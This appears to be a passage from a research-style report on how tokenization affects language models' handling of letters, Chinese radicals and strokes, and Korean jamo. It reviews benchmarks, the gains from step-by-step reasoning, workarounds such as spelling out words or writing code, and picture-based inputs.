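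They then multiplied the output of a late feed-forward block by −0.5. This corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models and about 5% in Gemma, which makes the same kind of error. In Qwen, it fixed 84 answers overall but broke 182. The late layers do influence the wrong answers, but if they were only hiding correct ones, more correct answers would have survived the change.

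### Small models and a single step

Datta and colleagues describe the failure as structural because models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did no better than those with 2 or 3 billion. That range is too narrow to support a claim about scale. GPT-4o counted letters correctly 89% of the time on CharBench, also without writing out any steps, so a larger model with the same kind of tokenizer can evidently do much of the task internally. Datta and colleagues tested only single English words, and they say their results may not apply to much larger models.

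The letter questions of Datta and colleagues allowed one token for the answer, and the apple and list prompts asked for just a number, so these tests measure only what a model can count in a single step, without writing anything down. When Ait Hou and colleagues instead told Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B to list the items before giving the number, all three scored between 97% and 100% on lists of 10 to 15 items.

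## How far does step-by-step reasoning overcome the problem?

Writing out the items one by one let three open models count almost every list correctly. The same method works on letters, where it also puts the letters into the model's context as separate tokens.

If GPT-4 spells out "strawberry" before answering, each letter it writes becomes a separate token, and it can keep a running total:

| Letter written | s | t | r | a | w | b | e | r | r | y |
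|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r's so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The model writes the top row one letter at a time, using the spellings it learned in training. Each number in the bottom row depends only on the letter above it and the number before it. The model then copies the last number as its answer. The small models that Datta and colleagues tested had to do all of this in a single step.

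When a model spells out a string before counting its letters, it may still misspell the string, as GPT-4o mini did when it dropped two letters from a string of a's and b's, or spell it correctly and then miscount. This method both exposes the letters and replaces one hard step with many easy ones. Either change can raise the score, so a higher score isn't automatically evidence that hidden letters were the problem.

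### Reasoning, practice and examples compared

Xu and Ma also compared several ways of improving their models' scores on the four questions about English words from their splitting test. GPT-4o scored between 82% and 92% without help, and close to 100% on all four when it reasoned first.

One transcript shows Llama 3 correcting itself. It first counted two a's in "confusable", but when told to reason, it spelled out c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e and counted one. It also said at first that "Elvp" was part of "Elvis", then spelled out both and found that the fourth letters differ.

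Xu and Ma tried four kinds of reasoning. In the simplest, chain of thought, the model writes its steps before the answer. In the others, it takes a majority vote over several attempts, revises its own answer, or explores several partial solutions. All four helped a great deal. The majority vote was the most consistent, although adding more attempts brought no clear further gain.

The baseline already included some reasoning because the models could write more than a number. When a reworded prompt for counting different letters restricted the answer to an integer, GPT-4o's score fell from 89% to 53%. The prompt differed in other ways too, but Xu and Ma also found a gap between free-form and number-only answers in some models, and attributed it to steps that the models wrote without being asked. Reasoning therefore probably improved GPT-4o's score by more than the rise from 89% to nearly 100%.

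Practice did much less. Besides letter counting, Xu and Ma fine-tuned Llama 3 on each of the other three tasks, and they tested every version on all four:

| Practised on | Count a letter | Find a substring | Count all letters | Count different letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6 | 58.2 | 74.6 | 57.8 |
| Count a letter | 70.4 | 54.9 | 64.4 | 35.0 |
| Find a substring | 30.6 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 31.4 |
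| Count all letters | 28.2 | 56.6 | 74.2 | 22.8 |
| Count different letters | 45.0 | 56.4 | 39.4 | 87.2 |

Two of the four kinds of practice improved the model's score on their target task. Scores on the substring question, where guessing earns 50%, hardly moved. Most of the other scores fell, which again suggests that practice on one task taught the model a routine for that task rather than how tokens are spelled. Practice on counting different letters also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 79% to 73%.

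Adding worked examples to the prompt helped the open models count a letter, and eight examples helped more than four. But on the substring question and on counting different letters, examples made GPT-4o and most of the open models worse.

#### Writing a program instead

Xu and Ma also tested models that developers had specialised in mathematics or programming. These did no better than general models when they answered in words. The programming models nevertheless solved the tasks when asked to write Python, which Xu and Ma then ran. For "strawberry" the program can be a single line:

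`print("strawberry".count("r"))`

Python stores the word as ten characters, so it can process the letters directly. The model only has to copy the word into the program, which it can do with the same tokens it received, without learning any spelling. The programs' success therefore isn't evidence that the models could identify the letters. It does show that a model that can run code can avoid the problem entirely, provided it uses that ability.

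### Written steps on TASE

Zhao and colleagues ran five models on their benchmark with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The last two columns break the gain down by type of task:

| Model | Without | With | Gain on structure tasks | Gain on whole-unit tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 24.56 | 37.27 | 11.17 | 14.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.80 | 18.45 | 4.06 | 7.25 |
| Doubao-pro | 19.87 | 22.94 | 1.43 | 4.70 |
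| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.72 | 13.69 | 2.77 | 1.16 |
| Doubao-lite | 16.31 | 16.44 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

In the three models that gained most from written steps, the gains were larger on tasks about whole words and characters than on tasks about their internal structure. If written steps helped mainly by exposing hidden letters, the structure tasks should have gained more. General benefits, such as keeping track of a long count, explain this pattern better.

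Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out abilities a model already has but can't supply missing ones, which would explain why Doubao-lite didn't improve. The table gives this limited support, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5-14B both started below Doubao-lite and gained more. The o1-mini result is also hard to interpret, because o1-mini is a reasoning model that works through hidden steps whatever the prompt.

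Even with reasoning, no model in the table reached 40%, while people scored 89%. Some of the ten tasks, such as recognising a character from a grid of 0s and 1s, don't become easy when a model writes out letters.

### SubTokenTest

Hou and colleagues published SubTokenTest in January 2026. They kept the logic of each task simple, so that mistakes would mostly come from handling characters. The ten tasks fall into four domains:

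- **Sequence transformation:** typing logs, Morse and Caesar ciphers, and notations for DNA, RNA and proteins.
- **Text clean-up:** restoring words in which lookalike symbols replace letters, and masking the middle digits of phone, card and ID numbers.
- **Structured data:** drawing aligned tables and reading tree diagrams made of text.
- **Spatial patterns:** reading maps, game boards and other pictures made of characters.

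Nine models were tested on 1,700 questions. The typing logs produced the sharpest contrast. In one version, the model writes out a word as someone types it, so "perfect" becomes p, pe, per and so on. In the other, it receives a log with backspaces and has to give the final text. For example, "chixna", three backspaces and "na" should give "china".

GPT-4 wrote 90% of the logs correctly when the task made it spell the word as part of the answer, which forces even a model that doesn't reason to go step by step. In the second task, a model can answer straight away. GPT-4 did so and got every log wrong, while GPT-5 got them all right.

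Two years of development separate GPT-4 from GPT-5, and they have different tokenizers. The Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a closer match, because DeepSeek made R1 by training the base version of V3 to reason. Scores are the percentage of exactly correct answers:

| Task | V3 | R1 | Tokens written by V3 | Tokens written by R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a typing log | 86 | 95 | 21 (both log tasks) | 2,102 (both log tasks) |
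| Recover text from a typing log | 0 | 94 | | |
| Mask private numbers | 54 | 96 | 241 | 3,216 |
| Convert biological sequences | 77 | 85 | 485 | 3,150 |
| Restore disguised words | 70 | 77 | 1,366 | 10,151 |
| Ciphers | 30 | 43 | 814 | 14,971 |
| Draw aligned tables | 41 | 24 | 425 | 15,281 |

Reasoning raised the score of V3's descendant on the typing logs from zero to 94% with the same tokenizer, so hidden letters can't have made the task impossible. But recovering text from a log also requires carrying out a series of deletions in order, which would be hard to do in one step even if every letter were visible. The improvement therefore doesn't show how much of the original difficulty came from tokenization.

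The low cipher scores are partly due to strict marking, which counts a long passage as wrong if it contains one wrong letter. R1's answers were on average 96% similar to the correct ones. Reasoning made R1 worse at drawing tables, although GPT-5 drew 36% of tables correctly, compared with 21% for GPT-4.

#### What the reasoning costs

On the typing logs, R1 wrote 100 times as many tokens as V3, and GPT-5 wrote 1,011 where GPT-4 wrote 22. The number of extra tokens varies a great deal between tasks, and models don't always need so many. Hou and colleagues ran OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high reasoning effort. On the typing logs, the high setting used 1,997 tokens instead of 676 and scored two points higher. On disguised words, it used about five times as many tokens and raised the score from 20% to 47%.

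Small models didn't reliably benefit from step-by-step reasoning. Hou and colleagues tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had retrained to imitate R1's reasoning, and compared them with the ordinary versions. With 7 billion parameters, the retrained version did worse on most tasks, and neither version recovered any text from a typing log. With 32 billion, the retrained version wrote 42% of typing logs correctly, compared with 13% for the ordinary version, but restored only 1% of disguised words, compared with 12%.

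Hou and colleagues think the small models can't keep track of the letters well enough for extra steps to help. A simpler possibility is that the models misspell words, so every later step starts from the wrong letters. Some of the zeros may also come from the marking, which counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required tags.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning is always better. They gave the 7-billion-parameter imitator biological sequences of 20 units and fixed the length of its reasoning at seven values from 256 to 16,384 tokens. When the model was about to stop too early, they inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue, and when it ran over, they cut it off. Its answers improved up to 512 tokens, levelled off at their best between 1,024 and 2,048, and got worse after that.

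The peak was found in one small model on one task. That model scored 0% on biological sequences in the main test, so the curve tracks how similar its answers were to the correct ones. R1 wrote 3,150 tokens on the same sequences and got 85% right. Forcing a model to continue after it has finished can also lead it to change a correct answer, which may explain part of the decline.

### Where the newest models stand

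A video that spread in September 2026 suggests that the problem isn't quite gone. In it, a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen", and it answered three. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that ChatGPT then spelled the word correctly, with all four e's, but kept insisting on three despite several corrections.

An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can hand hard questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so. The error therefore wasn't GPT-6's, although the voice mode had identified itself as GPT-6. One clip can't show how common such errors are, but it is a good example of spelling that comes too late, because the model answered "three" before it spelled anything. The earlier S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y error was similar.

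For the leading models, the broadest evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. It tested 18 models from several companies, without outside tools, on 544 elementary questions covering arithmetic, counting, following instructions and reading images. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

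The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. When Kelly and colleagues required a correct answer on every repeat of every variant in a group, the same models passed 80.5% to 92.4% of the groups. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

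These figures overstate how often the models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had got it wrong in four tries in May or June 2026. Questions about images account for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less with those than with text and symbols. One image question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a photographed neon sign. The letters reach the model as an image, so a wrong answer is weak evidence about subword tokens.

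The exam covers too many skills to serve as a letter test, so the evidence on letters in the newest models is indirect. In the January 2026 results, the slightly older GPT-5 scored 98% at masking private numbers, nearly as high as on the typing logs. By October even a 20-billion-parameter open model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave the right length for all 200 random strings in one test by Larni and colleagues. Letter errors in current leading models are probably rare when the model reasons first. Errors are more likely when the model answers at once, or when an application sends the question to a weaker model.

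Step-by-step reasoning often doesn't help models count long runs of identical items. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count items such as a's separated by commas. Claude Sonnet 5 was usually right up to 89 items and Claude Fable 5 up to 317, far more than any word requires. But across 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off, turning it on left the median limit unchanged while using about 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan explain that a written note helps only if the model can tell which item it refers to, and nothing distinguishes identical items from one another. This problem rarely affects words, because their letters are few and mostly different, as in "strawberry".

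### A cure or a workaround?

Spelling out words is a workaround, though a very good one for models that can spell. It doesn't change the input, so the model has to spell the word again each time a question depends on its letters. The model also has to recognise when individual characters matter, which is easy when someone asks about the r's in "strawberry" but harder when they are only a small part of the task, such as masking a card number in a letter to a customer. Without reasoning, V3 masked little more than half of such card numbers correctly.

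Xu and Ma argue from GPT-4o's near-perfect scores with step-by-step reasoning that the model already had the necessary knowledge, so tokenization can't be the real barrier. Their claim about knowledge is convincing. Reasoning adds no new information about spelling, so GPT-4o had already learned whatever it wrote down, and its earlier errors were failures to use that knowledge. But it doesn't follow that tokenization isn't the barrier. Writing out the letters would help if tokens hid them, and a model that read letters directly wouldn't need to do it. The result counts against the strict version of the hypothesis but not the weaker one, that tokens make letter tasks harder.

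One can test the weaker claim by holding the reasoning fixed and changing only whether the letters are visible. The earlier experiment with random strings of a's and b's came close to this. GPT-4o mini counted step by step in every format and still did far better when each letter was in quotes, so hidden letters mattered there even with reasoning.

Large models have learned the spelling of common English words, and for these words reasoning closes most of the gap. They may not have learned other kinds of structure that tokenization hides. On TASE, which includes Chinese and Korean, the reasoning model R1 scored 94.6% at counting whole words and characters, and V3 scored 63.1%. At counting the parts inside them, R1 scored 75.0% and V3 scored 71.3%. Those parts include the components of Chinese characters, which a model can list only if it has learned them.

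## What hides the radicals and strokes of a character?

A model can recover the letters of an English word by writing the word with spaces between the letters. It can't recover the parts of a Chinese character this way, because people hardly ever write characters in pieces.

The smallest pieces of a character are strokes, the single movements of the pen, which Chinese dictionaries sort into five basic types. *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters* (Wu, Stratos and Xu, 2024) compiled data on 14,648 characters, which have 11.5 strokes on average and at most 39. Strokes form larger components called radicals. For example, 花 ("flower", pronounced huā) has the grass radical 艹 on top, which hints at its meaning, and 化 (pronounced huà) below, which hints at its sound. A component that hints at the meaning is called a semantic radical. But in a sample of 100 characters, Wu and colleagues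 found 12 in which no component helped with either meaning or sound.

Korean writing groups letters called jamo into a square block for each syllable. The block 쏠 contains ㅆ (a tense s), ㅗ (o) and ㄹ (l).

### What the character code gives away

Unicode numbers the modern Korean syllables by a rule. There are 19 opening consonants, 21 vowels and 28 endings, one of which is "no final consonant". With each list numbered from 0, the code of a syllable is

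44032 + (opening × 21 + vowel) × 28 + ending.

In 쏠 the opening is number 10, the vowel is 8 and the ending is 8, so the code is

44032 + (10 × 21 + 8) × 28 + 8 = 50144.

The rule also works backwards. Subtracting 44032 from the code point leaves 6112. Dividing that by 28 gives 218 and a remainder of 8, which is the ending. Dividing 218 by 21 gives 10, which is the opening, and a remainder of 8, which is the vowel.

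A short program can therefore split any Korean syllable into its jamo. A language model can't simply do the same, because it doesn't receive the number 50144. UTF-8 turns that number into the bytes 236, 143 and 160, and a tokenizer may merge these into one token. Even the separate bytes don't correspond to individual jamo, because the last byte repeats every 64 codes and the endings repeat every 28. Syllables with the same first two bytes usually start with the same consonant, but no byte stands for the vowel or the ending alone.

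Chinese characters follow no such formula. Unicode's main block lists them much as a dictionary does, by radical and then by the number of remaining strokes. The bytes below are in hexadecimal, where E6 means 230:

| Character | Meaning | Radical | Remaining strokes | Code | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 江 | river | water | 3 | 27743 | E6 B1 9F |
| 池 | pond | water | 3 | 27744 | E6 B1 A0 |
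| 河 | river | water | 5 | 27827 | E6 B2 B3 |
| 海 | sea | water | 7 | 28023 | E6 B5 B7 |
| 木 | tree | tree | 0 | 26408 | E6 9C A8 |

The four water characters all start with E6, but so does 木, because one first byte covers 4,096 codes. The first two bytes together cover only 64. In *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, Haslett (2025) measured how often characters with the same leading bytes share a semantic radical, using 4,895 characters. Two characters picked at random shared one about 2% of the time, compared with 11% for characters with the same first byte and 84% for those with the same first two.

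The code contains little other information about the character. Nothing in the number 27743 shows that the right side of 江 is 工. The order of the codes carries some information about layout, since neighbouring characters often have the same radical in the same place. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to name a character's layout. It was right 39.8% of the time with Unicode codes in place of the characters, 43.8% with lists of strokes, and 13.9% with pinyin, the romanised pronunciation.

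What a model could find out about a character from its input alone therefore depends on the form of that input:

| Input | 쏠 | 江 |
|---|---|---|
| One token for the whole character | no parts | no parts |
| Separate bytes | usually the opening consonant | usually the water radical |
| A picture | every stroke | every stroke |

Replacing the tokenizer with bytes would solve only part of the problem. Character codes don't contain strokes, so a byte-level model would still have to learn them from text that describes the shapes of characters, and few writers describe those shapes stroke by stroke.

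### How tokens sway judgments about radicals

A character's bytes can hint at its radical, and a tokenizer can preserve that hint. GPT-4's tokenizer splits 茶 ("tea") into tokens 91994 and 114, and 茎 ("stem") into 91994 and 236. Both characters have the grass radical, and token 91994 stands for the two bytes they share. According to Haslett, characters that start with the same token share a radical about 70% of the time in GPT-4, 92% in Llama 3 and 94% in GPT-4o.

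Larger vocabularies make the hint rarer, because more characters become single tokens. GPT-4 splits 89% of Haslett's characters into several tokens, Llama 3 splits 64% and GPT-4o 57%. Some tokens also cross word boundaries. The Digital Orientalist's *To Merge or Not to Merge* describes Llama tokenizers that join 的 to 事 in a sentence where 事 belongs to the word 事物 ("things").

Haslett tested whether models rely on the hint by asking GPT-4, GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 whether two characters have the same semantic radical. Each character had four partners, which shared its radical, its first token, both or neither. For GPT-4o, the partners of 骆 ("camel", with the horse radical) included 骶 ("tailbone"), which has the bone radical but starts with the same token, and 驸 ("extra horse"), which has the horse radical but starts with a different one. The table shows how much each kind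 of match raised the probability of a "yes", in percentage points:

| Match | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same radical | 57 | 37 | 19 |
| Same first token | 22 | 54 | 43 |

The models had learned something about radicals that their tokens didn't show. But GPT-4o and Llama answered "yes" more often to pairs like 骆 and 骶 than to pairs like 骆 and 驸, even though only the second pair shares a radical. Haslett doesn't think those two models are more easily misled than GPT-4. Their tokenizers split mostly rare characters, so their test contained more characters that were rare in their training data.

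These figures allow for how similar the two characters are in meaning. Haslett measured this similarity with FastText, an older method that represents each Chinese character by the contexts it appears in and has no information about its bytes.

A question about radicals might itself push a model towards comparing tokens, so Haslett ran two more tests that didn't mention radicals. In the first, the models rated how similar two characters are in meaning, from 1 to 5. A shared first token raised the rating by 0.26 in GPT-4o and 0.74 in Llama, and it also raised GPT-4's. In the second, the models picked the odd one out of five characters, four of which always shared a radical and a first token. They were 29 to 46 percentage points less likely to pick the fifth character if it started with that token too. Tokens evidently affect what the models treat as similar in meaning, at least for characters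 on their own. Haslett expects the effect to be smaller for characters in a sentence.

#### One token or three

Haslett next compared characters that are one token with characters that the tokenizer splits into three single bytes. The table gives the average probability of the right answer:

| Question | GPT-4, one token | GPT-4, three tokens | GPT-4o, one token | GPT-4o, three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
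| Do these two share a radical? (they do) | 22% | 99% | 43% | over 99% |
| Which of five has a different radical? | 41% | 99% | 59% | over 99% |

Characters with a token of their own are much more common in text, so a model that relied on what it had read about characters should have done better on them, but both models did far worse. This fits the tokenizer blindness hypothesis, though the GPT-4o figures for three-token characters come from only 17 pairs and 9 groups of five.

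The models could have gotten their high scores on three-token characters just by comparing first tokens, without having learned the radicals. Most characters with the same radical start with the same byte, while the comparison characters with other radicals were chosen almost at random and usually start with a different one. Haslett accepts this and sees it as the advantage of small tokens, since they give a model a clue that a single token for the whole character doesn't. The earlier tests show that relying on this clue leads to errors when it is wrong.

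The same thing happens in alphabetic languages. In 12 European languages, Haslett asked models to pick the odd one out among words with the same ending, such as "fermenting", "professing", "captioning", "enveloping" and "whimpering". GPT-4's tokenizer ends the first four words with the token "ing" and "whimpering" with "pering". Across all the languages, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked the word with the odd token 34% of the time and Llama 26%, compared with 20% for guessing.

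### Eight languages and a cipher

Haslett's tests asked models to judge characters. The EXECUTE benchmark asks models to edit them. These are average scores in percent on its letter and word tasks, with the languages in order of how many characters a token covers:

| Language | Characters per token | Llama 3.3, 70B | Qwen 2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.48 | 96.4 | 74.4 |
| Chinese | 1.20 | 79.7 | 83.6 |
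| Japanese | 1.22 | 74.6 | 77.9 |
| Korean | 1.25 | 76.1 | 80.8 |
| Hindi | 1.31 | 56.4 | 86.2 |
| Arabic | 1.90 | 67.8 | 68.6 |
| Russian | 2.14 | 67.8 | 71.2 |
| English | 3.05 | 75.2 | 77.3 |

Both models did worse in Arabic and Russian, where a token contains about two characters, than in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. English is an exception because the average includes word tasks, on which models do very well in English. The two models' scores in Hindi differ widely, so the tokenizer can't be the only influence.

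Edman and colleagues tested whether a bias toward real words lowers models' scores by using a cipher that replaces each English letter with an Amharic one. Llama 3.3 averaged 98.0% on the enciphered text, against 75.2% on ordinary English. When they split ordinary English into single-byte tokens, the average fell to 39.4%. Accuracy on letter swaps rose from 12.7% to 29.0%, but accuracy on word swaps fell from 90.9% to 6.6%, and the model produced random capitals and extra spaces.

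Both versions expose every letter, so letter visibility can't explain the gap of almost 60 points. Llama's training included little English in single bytes, which probably accounts for much of the gap. A bias toward familiar words may account for some of the rest, since the cipher removes that bias and the bytes don't.

#### Taking characters apart

For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, EXECUTE also includes tasks on the parts of a character. Most Japanese text mixes syllable signs with kanji, which are characters of Chinese origin, and the Japanese tasks use the kanji. The table gives the highest score that any of 11 models reached:

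| Task | Example | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 晚 into 日 and 免 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 66.4 |
| Combine | 日 and 免 into 晚 | 22.8 | 20.3 | 63.9 |
| Contains | Is there a 日 in 晚? | 81.1 | 86.4 | 96.6 |

Llama 3.3 averaged 79.7% on the Chinese character and word tasks but correctly split only 1.8% of Chinese characters into radicals. Its tokens mostly correspond to whole characters, so it can handle characters as units without having learned their components.

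The "contains" scores look much better, but guessing scores 50, and a model can often infer a radical from the character's meaning. Edman and colleagues expect 木 ("tree") to be easier to identify in 樟 ("camphor tree") than 章 ("chapter"), which adds nothing to the meaning. They left strokes out of the benchmark because a first attempt with them went so badly.

Tokenization is unlikely to explain the gap between Chinese and Korean, because a character takes three bytes and a token covers about 1.2 characters in both scripts. Edman and colleagues suggest that Korean blocks are simpler or are split into their parts more often in training text. The 11,172 Korean syllables in Unicode use only 67 initial consonants, vowels and final consonants, whereas Wu and colleagues counted 2,132 different radicals in 14,648 Chinese characters. A model therefore has far more parts to learn in Chinese and fewer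 examples of each.

### What models have learned from text about shapes

Wu and colleagues tested about twenty models from 2023 and 2024 on the layout, radicals and strokes of Chinese characters. They gave some of the models a picture of the character as well. These are GPT-4's results, next to those of a program that always gives the most common answer:

| Task | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4, with picture | Most common answer |
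|---|---|---|---|
| Name the layout, out of 100 | 35.4 | 23.3 | 52.9 |
| Name the first radical | 57.9% | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| Name the second radical | 6.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Name the first stroke | 27.0% | 24.0% | 31.8% |
| Count the strokes (average error) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

These scores overstate typical performance because Wu and colleagues ran every task five times and reported the best run. Even so, GPT-4 had learned nothing useful about stroke order. It could roughly estimate the number of strokes in a character and often name the first radical. Claude 3 named the first radical 70% of the time and the second 5.6% of the time.

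If the models had learned characters as shapes, the second radical should be nearly as easy to identify as the first. Wu and colleagues point out that the first radical often relates to the character's meaning, so a model could guess it the way it guesses that an adverb contains a y. They also think the models read explanations of radicals in their training text. The order of characters in Unicode may help too, where the tokens expose it. The results don't show which of these sources the models used, but all of them help most with the main radical, and none gives the strokes.

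Wu and colleagues then tried supplying the radicals. They gave models five-word stretches of Chinese and asked for the part of speech of the middle word. On one collection of modern text, GPT-3.5 scored 59.1 out of 100 without help, 64.6 when prompted to break unfamiliar words into radicals itself, and 67.6 when the prompt listed the correct ones. Correct radicals helped all seven models on all three collections tested, one of them Tang dynasty poetry, although GPT-4 gained only about a point. On the modern text, Baidu's small model ERNIE-Lite lost 2.1 points when it had to find the radicals itself and gained 5.7 when it received them, so it could use radicals but hadn't learned them well enough to identify them reliably. On two other tasks, recognising names and dividing sentences into words, prompting models to look for radicals had mixed results.

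### Supplying the structure in training

A developer can also build the parts of characters into the model. Unicode has symbols for layouts, so ⿰日免 means 日 to the left of 免, which makes 晚. Wu and Yan (2026), in *CNM-BERT*, added such decompositions to BERT, a model that reads text and fills in missing words instead of writing. Their method works as follows:

1. Look up the character's decomposition and arrange it as a tree. 花 has 艹 above 化, and 化 has 亻 to the left of 七.
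2. Give every component and layout symbol a learned list of numbers.
3. Combine the lists from the bottom of the tree upwards, so that 亻 and 七 first make 化, and 化 and 艹 then make 花.
4. Merge the result with the character's usual embedding.

They fine-tuned this model and several others on the data of Wu and colleagues and then tested them on different characters. The scores are out of 100:

| Model | Extra input | Layout | Radicals | Layout, characters not in the vocabulary | Radicals, characters not in the vocabulary |
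|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBERT | none | 89.1 | 81.0 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
| ChineseBERT | pictures and pronunciation | 90.8 | 82.3 | 66.2 | 48.4 |
| CNM-BERT | decompositions | 92.1 | 86.0 | 76.0 | 56.1 |

The first row suggests that a model can recover structure missing from the input, at least for characters in its vocabulary, although Wu and Yan argue that no amount of scale can do this. MacBERT receives only an ID for each character, yet after training on labelled examples it scored 81 on the radicals of characters that weren't in those examples. Some of that information must have been in the embeddings it learned from ordinary text.

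The big gains are on characters outside the vocabulary. BERT models replace all of these with the same "unknown" symbol, so a model without extra input can't tell them apart and was bound to fail. Large language models mostly use tokenizers that fall back on bytes, so they don't lose characters this way. Wu and Yan also warn that the test labels and the decompositions they gave the model probably come from overlapping sources, in which case the model may just be repeating its input. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because they report one baseline's layout score on these characters as 12.4 in one table and 34.2 in another.

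Layout information helped, since the layout score on the missing characters fell from 76.0 to 58.3 when Wu and Yan supplied the components without their arrangement. On ordinary language tasks the whole method added little, averaging 71.0 against 70.5 for MacBERT.

In *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling*, Xiang and Guan (2026) replaced character IDs with pictures of the characters. They trained models that differed only in their input to predict the next character of news text. After 0.4% of the training, a model given 8 × 8 pixel pictures predicted 12.3% of characters correctly, compared with 5.8% for a model given IDs. By the end, both were at about 39%. A model given only the top half of each picture reached 38.6%.

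The head start came from similarities between the pictures. Before any training, characters with the hand radical, such as 打 ("hit"), 拍 ("pat") and 拉 ("pull"), had an average cosine similarity of 0.27 when represented as pictures and almost zero when represented as IDs. Xiang and Guan think the advantage faded because predicting text depends on which characters occur together, and both models could learn that from the text. But a model can learn when to write 打 without learning that a hand is part of it, so the equal final scores don't show that the two models learned the same amount about radicals.

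### Showing the model a picture

A picture of a character shows all its strokes, including any that the tokenizer or Unicode would hide. With training, a model can learn to identify a character's structure from the picture. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned PIXEL, a model that reads text as images and had previously been trained only on English, to name the layouts of Chinese characters. It scored 84.6, compared with 35.4 for GPT-4 without pictures.

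General chat models gained much less from pictures. GPT-4 was worse at naming a character's first radical when it had a picture. With pictures, Baidu's Ernie-4, trained for both Chinese and English, was better at naming later radicals than any model without them. It named the second radical 34% of the time, though Wu and colleagues could test it on only 100 characters. It often mistook a dense character for a common one that looks similar, and with rare characters it often failed to detect any character in the picture.

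Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness directly in *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*. They showed nine models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, photographs of handwritten Chinese sentences and asked them to find the malformed characters, such as those missing a stroke. Most models had an F1 score below 2 out of 100, and the best scored only slightly higher. Educated people were close to perfect on the same kind of task.

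Many models replaced the malformed characters with correct ones and reported no error, as in a sentence with faulty versions of 推 and 荐, which together mean "recommend". Others did mark errors, but on characters that were correct and merely untidy. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to image encoders trained mostly on natural scenes, where a missing line rarely changes the meaning, and to language training that rewards well-formed text. The models in CUTE similarly joined "c q n r w" into "conquer".

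Unicode makes it harder for a model to avoid correcting a malformed character when it copies out a sentence. The malformed character has no code point, so the model can't write it as it appears on the page. It has to notice the fault and mark it, or substitute a real character.

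## Why are characters drawn in dots so hard to recognise?

A malformed character has no code point, but you can still put it into text by drawing it as a grid of digits, with 1 for a filled cell and 0 for an empty one. Zhao and colleagues used such grids, called dot matrices, for one of the ten tasks in TASE. This task has the benchmark's widest gap between people and the best model. The gap is odd evidence for tokenizer blindness, though, because the grid puts the character's whole shape into the input.

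### Naming a character from its grid

Zhao and colleagues drew 976 characters on grids of 16 × 16 cells. They included digits, punctuation, Latin and Greek letters, Japanese kana (signs for syllables), Chinese characters and Korean syllables. The task has three parts:

1. Name the script of a character from the character itself.
2. Name the script from the grid.
3. Name the exact character from the grid, with the script given in the question.

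These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the models:

| Script | Script from character | Script from grid | Character from grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100.0 | 41.8 | 27.7 |
| Latin letters | 97.4 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
| Punctuation and symbols | 98.4 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Greek letters | 97.7 | 1.5 | 8.3 |
| Japanese kana | 96.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Chinese characters | 99.2 | 9.4 | 1.8 |
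| Korean syllables | 87.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

People scored 95.61% on the task as a whole. The best model, o3, scored 26.95%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 23.66%. GPT-4o scored 4.51%.

The paper's main results give Claude Sonnet 4 19.06% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 13.72%, while a case study in the appendix gives them 41.67% and 39.58%. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the easy first part may be the reason. A model that gets 97% on that part would average at least 32% over all three, which is more than any model scored in the main results, so those results probably cover only the two parts with grids. Adding a first part at 97% would raise the two Claude models to about 45% and 41%, close to the case-study scores.

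Most models couldn't even name the script from a grid. Picking one of the seven scripts at random would be right 14% of the time, and the models did worse than that on four of them. They scored 68% on symbols, but that may be only because they tended to answer "symbol" when they couldn't make out the shape. Zhao and colleagues infer that models can't tell similar symbols apart, citing characters such as the full-width colon used in Chinese text, which 96% of models classed as a symbol and none could name. But if "symbol" was the default answer, those models may have recognised nothing at all. The ordinary colon, which has nearly the same shape, was among the easiest characters, with 52% of models naming it.

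The other easy characters are mostly straight lines. Models did best on 1 (88%), a long dash (84%), I and the vertical bar (80% each) and H (68%). The hint about the script helps a great deal here, because an upright line is probably 1 if the question asks for a digit and I if it asks for a Latin letter. Models also did far better on a few simple Chinese characters than on the script as a whole, including 中 ("middle") at 43% and 三 ("three") at 40%.

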